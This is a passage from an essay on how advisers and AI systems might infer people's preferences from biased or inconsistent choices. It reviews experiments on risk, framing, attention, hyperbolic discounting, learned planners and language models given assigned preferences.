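P(agent | route) ∝ P(route | agent) × P(agent)

The discounting is hyperbolic, so an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so a month ahead the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. A naive agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, while a sophisticated agent does and may take a detour to avoid temptation.

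One naive agent, Alice, sets off towards the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She can't have set out for doughnuts, because the doughnut shop's other branch was closer. Suppose that k is 1 and that doughnuts are worth 10 to her. The nearest doughnuts are three steps from her starting point, and the café is five steps away. She heads for the café only if its value V satisfies V/6 > 10/4, which means V is above 15. When she is next to the doughnut shop, the café is still two steps away, and she gives in only if V/3 < 10, so V is below 30. The café is therefore worth between one and a half and three times as much to her as the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues likewise infer from their model that the café must be worth more to Alice than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them, unless her actions are very random.

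In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, taking a detour that avoids a doughnut shop. A model that allows only for random error infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a 59 percent probability that it prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split.

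People's explanations matched the model more clearly. After seeing an agent choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the most plausible reason for a route like Alice's. Without that history, they more often wrote that she didn't know about the closer doughnut shop or liked the other branch better. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the route only if the values fall within a narrow range.

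These experiments show that the model's inferences resemble those people make about simple stories. They can't show that the inferences are correct, because the agents are fictional. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgment. As with model A, treating the discounting as a bias is a normative assumption.

### Lotteries without risk

An adviser who removes probability weighting and loss aversion from the patient's answer is treating them as mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for evidence that they are mistakes by taking the risk out of gambles. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100,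 which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values that mirror at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Their lottery valuations followed prospect theory. They undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and they gave too much weight to unlikely losses and too little to likely ones. This fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors, and apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

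Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from complexity, because people use rough shortcuts to avoid the effort of working out what a lottery or a mirror is worth. He does not deny that people have attitudes to risk, but doubts that the way they value lotteries reveals them. He therefore argues that welfare analysis should not accommodate probability weighting or loss aversion.

If he is right, an adviser has good reason to subtract both from the patient's answer, but less reason to trust the amount subtracted. Oprea also had some participants state their valuations without a price list, which changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Parameters estimated from one kind of question about money may therefore be a poor guide to the shortcuts someone uses when an interviewer asks about surgery.

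### Whether participants noticed that the risk was gone

The mirrors are evidence of mistakes about lotteries only if participants understood that the mirrors were riskless. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75 percent of participants had got at least one comprehension question about the payment rules wrong. The other 25 percent mostly behaved as prospect theory predicts when valuing lotteries, but their median valuation of each mirror was at or close to its expected value. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

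Some of these people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries, but even random answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose four-fifths of participants value every mirror correctly and the rest pick amounts between $0 and $25 at random, averaging $12.50. The mean valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and for a mirror worth $22.50 it is $20.50. On average, the group seems to treat 10 percent as 18 percent and 90 percent as 82 percent, although nobody in it weights probabilities.

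In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result depends on using medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory for every mirror that tested one of the patterns. About three-quarters of individual deviations went in that direction, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors were still correlated. He adds that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along, so an early error does not show that someone was still confused later.

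Both descriptions of the data are accurate, because most of the people who made no errors valued the mirrors correctly and a substantial minority did not. But careless answers pull a mean towards the middle of the scale, so we can't tell from the means whether the minority used the same shortcuts as people facing real lotteries or had stopped paying attention.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) measured the confusion directly in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In the simplest task, participants chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30. The certain sum was $1 above the gamble's expected value half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone indifferent to risk would take it in 50 percent of tasks. The riskless version replaced the gamble with a formula whose result the participant would receive for certain. In the main experiment,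 some participants filled in a table of each option's possible payoffs before choosing.

| Task | How often people took the "safe" option |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 74% |
| No risk, but the participant's table showed some | 71% |
| No risk, and the participant's table showed none | 53% |

People avoided the "risky" option in riskless tasks mainly when they thought it was risky. In a follow-up that presented the options as Oprea had, reminding participants that there was no risk had a similar effect. With the reminder, they chose the "safe" option in 53 percent of riskless tasks, compared with 76 percent of risky ones.

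Oprea had suggested that errors on the comprehension questions identify inattentive people who take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, attentive people should be less averse to real risk as well. In the follow-up they were slightly more averse to it. Those who made no errors took the safe option in 81 percent of risky tasks and 49 percent of riskless ones, compared with 75 and 58 percent for everyone else. (In Oprea's own data, the people who made errors showed somewhat stronger patterns in lotteries too.)

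I think this is the best evidence in the dispute, and it removes most of the support that mirrors gave to subtracting the patient's attitude to risk. It bears less directly on loss aversion and overvaluing unlikely gains, because Bernheim and colleagues focused on other patterns. They also stress that failing to detect a flaw in a choice does not show it was sound.

### Attitudes to risk that may need no correction

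Complexity could also influence choices without causing errors. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) presents a model in which the value of a gamble is its expected utility minus a penalty for complexity, and the size of the penalty is part of the person's preferences. This seems unlikely for the mirrors, because $22.50 buys the same things however confusingly someone describes it. It is more plausible for a course of treatment with many possible outcomes, since the patient might have to live with the uncertainty for months.

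The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of probability weighting in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak argues, against expected utility theory, that a rational person can care about how the possibilities are spread out, and in particular about how bad the worst one is. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule is

value = u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst))

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r describes how much a chance of doing better than the worst outcome matters to the person, and it is as much up to them as their utilities are. Many people who choose gambles 1 and 4 from Savage's list, and whom expected utility theory convicts of an error, are consistent by this rule.

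The rule has the same form as the correction for probability weighting. If the patient's r(0.9) is 0.71, the condition is worth 0.71, as before. But Buchak would also use r to evaluate the operation. If r(0.8) is 0.61, the operation is worth 0.61 and the patient should refuse it. She and an adviser who follows Bleichrodt and colleagues could therefore estimate the same numbers from the patient's answers and still give opposite advice.

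No experiment can easily settle this disagreement. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove that someone who fully understands their options and chooses the best one by their own criteria should have had different criteria. But there are arguments against Buchak's rule. R. A. Briggs, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), shows that people who follow it can face a series of choices in which they adopt a plan that is worse than another available plan whatever happens. A defender can reply that the patient faces only one operation, which is a fair reply for this patient but less so for someone who makes many small financial decisions.

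The patient's caution about a 10 percent risk of death is also easier to defend than the rest of Tversky and Kahneman's curve. With γ at 0.61, a 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5 percent, so the same person would be cautious about likely gains and eager for long shots. Buchak's rule allows this combination, but wanting to avoid the worst outcome does not explain the eagerness for long shots.

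Her argument does not support loss aversion that depends on how an outcome is described. The rule applies to final outcomes, so describing an outcome as a gain over death or as a loss from the patient's present health makes no difference. An adviser could therefore remove loss aversion and keep the weighting. With the estimates used above, the condition would then be worth 0.65 and the operation 0.61, so the adviser would tell the patient to refuse the operation.

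## Counting only choices made under good conditions

An adviser who subtracts a bias has to know how strong it is. In the patient's case, changing γ from 0.61 to 0.8 reversed the advice about the operation. Alternatively, the adviser can decide which conditions allow people to choose well and rely only on choices made under those conditions, without modelling the bias.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for ranking options by a person's choices. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any menu or frame that the adviser counts. A single exception therefore leaves the two options unranked.

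The rule doesn't need a theory of how people decide or an inner rational agent. Its rankings also can't form a cycle, as long as the person would choose something from every menu. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, the person couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option loses to another on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes imply that the person could have improved on a choice the adviser counts.

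Partial answers can still be useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim imagines someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. The adviser can then say that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. When frames have little influence, the range is narrow and the rule gives nearly the same answer as standard economics.

The rule does not rank the two lunches, because the diner ordered each dish on many days when the other was available. Looking at one frame at a time does not help, because the diner sometimes ordered a burger even a day ahead. If the adviser first removes random error, as in bootstrapping, the advance orders and the counter orders still conflict. The recommendation then depends on which frame the adviser discards, since salad is unambiguously chosen in the advance orders and the burger in the counter orders.

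It is also debatable whether the time of ordering is only a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else did the choosing. A car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. But "ordered by the diner a day ahead" stops being true when an adviser places the order, so it is a condition of choice. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger differently, as a fact that affects what a meal is worth. A full description of an option would then say what the diner eats if hungry and what they eat if not. An advance order form that allowed "a burger, but only if I'm very hungry" might therefore remove some of the conflict.

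This test assumes that people don't care about the act of choosing, but the diner in model B enjoys looking virtuous. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives a similar example. Someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty, but would be happier if another person imposed an unequal split in their favour. They would choose the equal split whenever they had the choice, so their choices could never reveal that they would be happier with the imposed one. Bernheim's solution is to define welfare by what people choose, without claiming to measure how well they feel. An adviser who wants the diner to feel better therefore can't rely on the diner's choices, even if they are perfectly consistent.

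### What justifies discarding a choice

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options, whether by overlooking some of them, forgetting a relevant fact, or wrongly predicting the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car because of this mistake isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

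Bernheim's 2016 article separates judgments about outcomes from judgments about how to reach them. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but it actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her choice of box is a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors in people's judgments about how to reach outcomes, but none in their judgments about the outcomes themselves.

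American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put tags showing the price with tax on some of a supermarket's products. Sales of those products fell by about 8 percent, although customers paid the same amount either way. It seems reasonable to discard the purchases made without the new tags, because some customers evidently had the wrong price in mind.

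The case for discarding either set of lunch orders is weaker. The diner can see both dishes at the counter and knows them well, so to discard the counter orders, the adviser would need evidence of a factual error, such as the diner forgetting how sleepy a burger makes them. To discard the advance orders, the adviser might show that the diner underestimates how hungry they will be. If the diner makes neither error and simply cares more about pleasure when lunch is close, an adviser following Bernheim and Rangel's standard keeps both sets of orders and makes no recommendation.

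Where the evidence is incomplete, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally marking some choices as suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes without them. This is sensible, and it would often show that a dispute about one frame doesn't affect the conclusion. In the lunch example, however, the conclusion depends on how that dispute is resolved.

### People whom the frame does not sway

Many records of behaviour contain a single choice from each of many people. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to learn from such records without deciding which frame is better. Suppose the lunch figures came from 100 people who each ordered once a day ahead and once at the counter, and that the counter only ever pushes people towards the burger. Eighty chose salad a day ahead, and 30 chose it at the counter. The 30 who chose salad at the counter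 must also have chosen it a day ahead, and the 20 who chose a burger a day ahead must also have chosen one at the counter. The other 50 switched from salad to a burger. Of the 50 people who chose consistently, 30 (60 percent) prefer salad.

The adviser doesn't need to see anyone choose twice. If chance decides who orders when, and A and C are the shares choosing salad a day ahead and at the counter, then

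share of consistent choosers who prefer salad = C / (C + 1 − A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

This calculation is valid only if people's preferences don't depend on when they order, and if anyone who chooses the same dish in both frames really prefers it. The second condition would fail if another bias affected choices in both frames, for example because the menu always gave the burger the largest photograph.

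The 60 percent figure also assumes that the frame pushes everyone the same way. Suppose 10 of the 100 people are contrary, choosing a burger a day ahead but salad at the counter. Then only 20 people always choose salad and 10 always choose a burger, so 67 percent of the consistent choosers prefer salad. Goldin and Reck prove that contrary people always make the majority look smaller than it is, so 60 percent is a minimum.

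Data from more than two frames can sometimes show that a simple account of framing is wrong. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study labels such as "best-seller" and assume that a label can only make the labelled product more attractive. In their example, 70 percent of customers choose product a when nothing has a label, 45 percent when only b or only c has one, and 10 percent when both do. This can't happen under their assumption. Each label alone draws away 25 percent of customers, so the two together can draw away at most 50 percent, leaving a with at least 20 percent.

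The 60 percent figure describes people who already choose consistently. The 50 who were swayed are more likely to need advice, but the calculation doesn't show what they prefer. If all of them really want a burger, 30 of the 100 people prefer salad, and if all of them want salad, 80 do. Applying the 60 percent to everyone assumes that being swayed is unrelated to what a person wants, which is often doubtful. People who barely care which dish they get may follow the frame to save effort, and they may be more common among those who prefer one dish than among those who prefer the other.

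A weaker assumption is that, among people of the same age, income and so on, whether someone is swayed is unrelated to what they prefer. The adviser can then calculate the preferences of the consistent choosers in each group and apply them to the swayed people in that group.

Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily the frame sways people. Suppose the canteen gives some randomly chosen customers an extra minute to think, and 65 percent of them choose salad when ordering a day ahead and 35 percent at the counter. By the same reasoning as before, 35 percent now always choose salad and 35 percent always choose a burger. The extra minute has raised the share who always choose salad by 5 percentage points and the share who always choose a burger by 15. Only a quarter of the people who became consistent because of the extra minute prefer salad, so it would be a mistake to assume that 60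 percent of the swayed do.

Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before then, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1 percent did. After the company began enrolling them automatically, 85.9 percent took part. If automatic enrolment never causes anyone to opt out who would otherwise have signed up, 63.2 percent of employees would make the same choice under either system, and 77.7 percent of those prefer to be in the plan.

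| Assumption about the swayed employees | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1–85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Swayed because the decision matters less to them | 69.2% |

The first of the three precise estimates is probably too high, because groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to enrol. But all three are well above half, which is useful to a company choosing a default. They are less useful to an employee who has been swayed by the default, because even if 75 percent of similar colleagues want a pension, this employee may be one of the other 25 percent. Goldin and Reck also warn that the method would mislabel people who stay out of the plan under both rules only because they give too little weight to the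 future.

### Letting informed people set the standard

Some researchers decide in advance whose choices to trust. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues relied on the choices of experts. Shops in the United States sell their own versions of headache remedies, with the same active ingredients as the national brands, at a much lower price. The researchers combined the shopping records of a large panel of households with a survey of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. Pharmacists could name the active ingredient in a remedy 98 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the average respondent. They bought the national brand 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average shopper. For staples such as salt and sugar, the national brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar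 people who were not chefs.

If pharmacists want the same things from a headache remedy as everyone else, most people who pay extra for the brand are making a mistake. But pharmacists may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy saving money. Comparing them with people of similar income and education accounts for only some of these differences.

Knowing about a product may also change how well it works. In *Analgesic effects of branding in treatment of headaches* (1981), Alan Branthwaite and Peter Cooper gave 835 women branded or plain tablets, some with aspirin and some with no drug. The branded tablets relieved headaches better overall. If part of that relief comes from trusting the brand, a pharmacist who knows that the tablets are equivalent may get less of it than an ordinary customer does. Some customers would then be right to buy the expensive version, even though the pharmacist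 is right to buy the cheap one. The extra relief probably doesn't justify the whole difference in price, but an expert's choice can still be correct for the expert and wrong for someone else.

Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky, in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), informed ordinary consumers instead of comparing different kinds of people. About 1,500 Americans chose online, at a range of prices, between incandescent light bulbs and compact fluorescent ones, which use about a quarter of the electricity and last several times longer. Some then read about the running costs, and everyone chose again. The information raised the average amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by about $2.30, and the share choosing it at market prices by about 12 percentage points.

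Allcott and Taubinsky used the informed choices as their standard. They concluded that a moderate subsidy for fluorescent bulbs might make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone did not justify banning incandescent ones, because many informed people still wanted them. Some of them may have disliked the colour of fluorescent light, and information about electricity would not change that.

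The informed choices are a better standard for these consumers than a pharmacist's choices would be, because the consumers made them themselves. But a screen about running costs draws attention to money and away from the quality of the light, and participants may guess which bulb the researchers favour. Either effect would make $2.30 an overestimate of the original mistake. In a second experiment, similar information had no clear effect on what more than 1,000 shoppers bought in real stores. The shoppers may already have known enough, or they may have paid little attention to the information, in which case their purchases were not informed choices.

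### Options that nobody noticed

An option can also lose every time because the person overlooks it. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that unambiguous choice can then rank options in the wrong order. In their model, people choose the best of the options they notice, and removing an unnoticed option does not change what they notice. So if removing an option they did not choose changes their choice, they must have noticed that option and liked it less than the one they originally chose.

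Suppose a canteen serves various combinations of four dishes, and a diner orders as follows:

| Menu | Order |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, burger | Pasta |
| Soup, pasta | Soup |
| Soup, pasta, curry | Soup |
| Soup, curry | Curry |
| Soup, burger | Burger |
| Soup, burger, curry | Burger |
| Soup, pasta, burger, curry | Pasta |

When there is no soup, the diner prefers pasta to the burger and the burger to the curry.

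The diner never orders soup when there is a burger on the menu, so the burger is unambiguously chosen over the soup. But when the menu is soup, pasta and burger, the diner orders pasta, and taking the burger off makes them switch to soup. They must therefore have noticed the burger and preferred the pasta. When the menu is soup, pasta and curry, they order soup, and taking the pasta off makes them switch to curry, so they must have noticed the pasta and preferred the soup. Soup is therefore better than pasta, and pasta is better than the burger, which makes soup better than the burger. The orders would make sense if the canteen printed the soup in small type under the pasta, and a large photograph of the burger drew the diner's eye away from the soup.

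Bernheim and Rangel's rule predates this objection but partly answers it. They would discard any choice in which the person paid attention to only some of the options. The diner overlooked the soup on five of the seven menus in the table. On the other two, soup is unambiguously chosen over pasta, and pasta over the burger. Neither menu offers both soup and a burger, so the canteen would have to offer the two in equally large type to compare them directly.

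To give this reply, the adviser has to know what the diner noticed. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer this from the orders, but only by assuming a particular theory of attention. In his 2016 article, Bernheim is reluctant to rely on such theories because economists can predict the same choices from different theories and still disagree about which choices are good. Suppose that every option has two scores, and that people always choose the option with the highest first score among those whose second score is high enough. One economist says that the first score measures how noticeable an option is and the second how much the person wants it, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another swaps the labels, so people take the best option that is noticeable enough. A third thinks that both scores measure things people want.

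*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) shows that an analyst can sometimes infer what a product is worth to people without clean conditions or a record of what they noticed. In Patel's model, each customer ignores a product if its price is above a personal threshold, and the thresholds differ. All customers who consider the product agree about what it is worth. The analyst can therefore infer its value to every customer from the price at which the last buyers disappear.

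Suppose 70 percent of people buy a product at $4, 50 percent buy it at $6, some still buy it just below $10, and nobody buys it at $10. The price rises from $4 to $6.

| | Share of people | Loss if tastes differ | Loss if attention differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep buying | 50% | $2 | $2 |
| Stop buying | 20% | Between $0 and $2 | $6 |
| Never bought | 30% | $0 | $0 |

On the usual interpretation, people who stop buying at $6 value the product at between $4 and $6, so they lose little. In Patel's model they value it at $10, like everyone else. They were gaining $6 from each purchase and now gain nothing, because they have stopped looking. If the people who stop buying lose $1 on average under the usual interpretation, the average loss across everyone is $1.20, compared with $2.20 in Patel's model.

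The advice also differs. Someone who passes over the product whenever it costs $6 has unambiguously chosen to keep the money, and the usual interpretation agrees, but an adviser who accepts Patel's model would tell them to buy it. Patel proves that whenever purchases fit the usual model, with utility linear in price, they also fit the attention model, so we can't tell from sales figures which adviser is right. The assumption that everyone has the same tastes is also very strong, and Patel accepts that real customers probably differ in tastes and attention.

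### The values behind the choice of conditions

Discarding a choice because the person had the wrong price in mind requires a value judgment, but hardly anyone would dispute it, since almost everyone would rather know what they are paying. Discarding a choice is more controversial when the person has the facts right. Many economists would discard the counter orders because the diner is giving in to temptation. Bernheim objects that we could equally say people enjoy life when they live in the moment and overthink when they plan ahead. He notes that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too hard, and wonders whether economists who favour the long-term view are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

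Bernheim's own standard also rests on a value judgment. He discards only choices that rest on a misunderstanding, so he counts a craving as a legitimate reason to choose a burger if the diner knows what the burger will do to them. Someone who thinks a craving is never a legitimate reason would discard more choices. Even an adviser who discards nothing has taken a position, because a conflicting choice under any frame, including one that a salesperson designed, is then enough to prevent the adviser from ranking one option above another.

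Lecouteux and Mitrouchev therefore argue that theorists should say openly which values they use to infer welfare from inconsistent choices. A post on an LSE blog argues that the burden of proof is on the adviser, who needs specific grounds, such as a false belief, for calling one of several inconsistent choices wrong. This keeps an adviser who likes salad from calling the diner's other choices wrong for that reason alone. But if the diner really is making a mistake at the counter, the adviser will say nothing until someone finds such grounds.

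## Learning the errors from cases where the goal is known

An adviser could look for those grounds in situations where nobody disputes what the person wants. If we know the goal and see the behaviour, any gap between them must come from the planner. We can then use the same planner to infer preferences from behaviour where we don't know the goal.

Baseball umpires are an easy case because the rulebook gives the width of the strike zone, 17 inches. Suppose umpires call strikes across 19 inches, and also work in a junior league that has lost its rulebook, where they call strikes across 21 inches. If they always add two inches, the junior league's official zone must be 19 inches wide.

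This reasoning assumes that we know the goal. An umpire who calls extra strikes to speed up the game has a different goal, so those calls aren't mistakes. It also assumes errors carry over from one task to another. If umpires are more generous to young pitchers, the junior zone is narrower than 19 inches, but we couldn't tell that from their calls.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once, because goals are easiest to know in artificial tasks, where people's errors may be least like their errors elsewhere. In Oprea's riskless "mirrors", participants presumably wanted as much money as possible, so a wrong valuation was a mistake. Researchers then disputed whether people make the same mistake with real lotteries.

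Knowing which option someone wants may not be enough either. Suppose the diner goes on a diet for a few months and wants salad every day. They order it 96 percent of the time when ordering a day ahead and 72 percent of the time at the counter. Every burger is now a mistake, and burgers are seven times as common at the counter, but this doesn't show that the counter distorts the diner's choices. The log-odds for salad are 3.18 a day ahead and 0.94 at the counter, a gap of about 2.23, the same as in the original 200 lunches. The counter may have subtracted 2.23 from a strong preference for salad, or, as in model B, the public list of advance orders may have added 2.23 to a weaker one. If the first account is right, the diner preferred salad at the original lunches; if the second is right, they preferred the burger. To choose between the accounts, we would have to know how much the dieting diner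 wanted salad. An experimenter can fix that amount in a game played for points, but the game would leave out influences such as the smell of a grill.

### Planners learned from simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the method on simulated people, whose goals and errors the researchers could set. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and any move could slip sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, like the agents of Evans and colleagues, and one looked only a few steps ahead. One underestimated the chance of slipping, and another overestimated it. Six more planned in the same ways, but with random error added.

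In one variant, the researchers gave a neural network the true rewards on 7,000 grids and trained it to reproduce what a simulated person did there. They then froze the network and adjusted the estimated rewards on 1,000 other grids until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. The other variant used no known rewards. The researchers assumed the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

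They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. Averaging their results over the six simulated people without random error and the six with it gives:

| Method | Without random error | With random error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assume only random error | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
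| Start from perfect planning, then adjust | 87% | 86% |
| Assume perfect planning, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner from known rewards scored at least as well as the better of the two standard assumptions. Almost all of its advantage came from the two hyperbolic discounters with random error, for whom it raised the score from about 76 to about 99 percent. The variant without known rewards barely improved the score for those two. So known rewards helped most where a systematic bias and random error occurred together.

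The last row shows why Shah and colleagues were disappointed. The first four methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning. For people without random error, exact calculation with a partly wrong assumption beat the learned planner by nine points. The researchers concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, and recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming particular biases. When they neither used known rewards nor started from perfect planning, the score fell to about zero, which is the failure Shah described in the interview with Filan.

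These results are seven years old, and a modern network could probably approximate planning much better. But the method would still depend on two assumptions. The experiment satisfied both by giving the network the true rewards and giving each simulated person the same bias on every grid. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a consistent bias a strong one, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

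### When errors are informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that someone who makes errors is often easier to learn from than someone who never does. Suppose salad is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than a burger to a diner, and we want to know which. A perfectly rational diner orders salad every time in all three cases, so we can't learn the amount from their orders. A diner who follows the logit rule orders it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, respectively, so we can work out the amount from enough orders. We would need to know the amount if, say, the salad cost more than the burger.

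Systematic errors can help in the same way. Alice set out for the vegetarian café but gave in to doughnuts on the way, which showed that the café was worth between one and a half and three times as much to her as the doughnuts. If she had not discounted the future, she would have walked to the café and shown only that she preferred it.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated decision problems. Seven of them, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses. They found a similar effect with a simulated driver who wanted to change lanes and placed one of four weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so watching them removed less than 1 percent of the uncertainty about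 it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight was high enough, and watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

The analyst gets this benefit only by knowing what kind of error the person makes. In the salad example, we also need to know how carelessly the diner chooses. Chan and colleagues gave their analyst the correct planner. When the analyst instead wrongly assumed that all errors were random, the inferences could be worse than those made by ignoring the behaviour altogether. Cases with known goals are therefore more valuable, because they are one way to find out how a person errs.

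### Language models with assigned preferences

Researchers can try to assign preferences to language models, which they can't do with people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They wrote instructions for 23 characters with different priorities, such as one who cares only about the environment, and had the models play three games in those roles. In the first game, two players decide how many of their ten tokens to contribute each round. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the second, contributing too little risks a loss, and in the third, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

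The utility function is the same in every game. Leaving out a constant scale factor, it is

U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E

where X is the player's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e describe how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the concern for money. The planner has five more parameters: how closely choices follow the calculated values, how much the player discounts later rounds, how often they look only one round ahead, how strongly they tend to repeat their last action, and how often they pick at random. Abels and colleagues estimated all of these together from choices in 500 scenarios per game.

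The estimated preferences broadly matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but the exact values matched less well. Characters told to give money a weight of one third or one half had almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. Those told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the game with the risk of loss and 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

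These gaps have at least two explanations. The estimates may be wrong, or the models may not have adopted the priorities in their instructions, in which case the goals were not really known. Abels and colleagues tested this by fixing the preferences at the assigned values and fitting only the planner, the method used on the umpires. In every game, this predicted new choices less well than fitting the preferences and planner together. Estimates of the concern about inequality also tended to be closer to each other across games than to the instructions. This suggests the models departed from their instructions somewhat, and fairly consistently.

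The study also found mixed evidence on whether errors carry over. A model of preferences and errors fitted in one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the player followed its instructions perfectly. But choices in 15 separate tasks designed to measure preferences, ten of them established and five new, predicted choices in the games poorly. When no character was assigned, all three language models seemed to value the partner's money about as much as their own in those tasks, but hardly at all in the games. Abels and colleagues warn that fitting preferences and errors together does not prove that they have separated the two. A small contribution, for example, could come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to look ahead.

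*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses artificial agents with fixed preferences to study how people infer each other's motives. A chooser repeatedly picks one of two ways to pay themselves and another player, and an observer predicts each choice before seeing it. All payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 5, drawn at random. This makes it possible to separate motives that look identical when players divide a fixed sum, where giving more to a poorer partner also narrows the gap. If both options pay the chooser 3 and the other player gets either 3 or 5, someone who wants to help picks the 5 and someone who dislikes inequality picks the 3.

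Their Utility Bayesian Model starts with a spread of possible preferences and, after every choice, gives more weight to those that made the choice likely. In simulations it recovered the true preferences, which the researchers had set. It also matched people's predictions about the artificial agents better than models without Bayesian updating, and better than more than 15,000 models that sorted choosers into types. This match shows that the model describes how people read others, whether or not they read them correctly. The version that Stanley and colleagues describe for these tests allows only random error in choices, so it could not learn a bias such as the diner's at the counter.

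### What raters expect of the system they are training

Developers of language models use human choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developers train a reward model to score the chosen outputs higher. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Developers usually fit the reward model using the logit rule, which treats every departure from a rater's preferences as random error.

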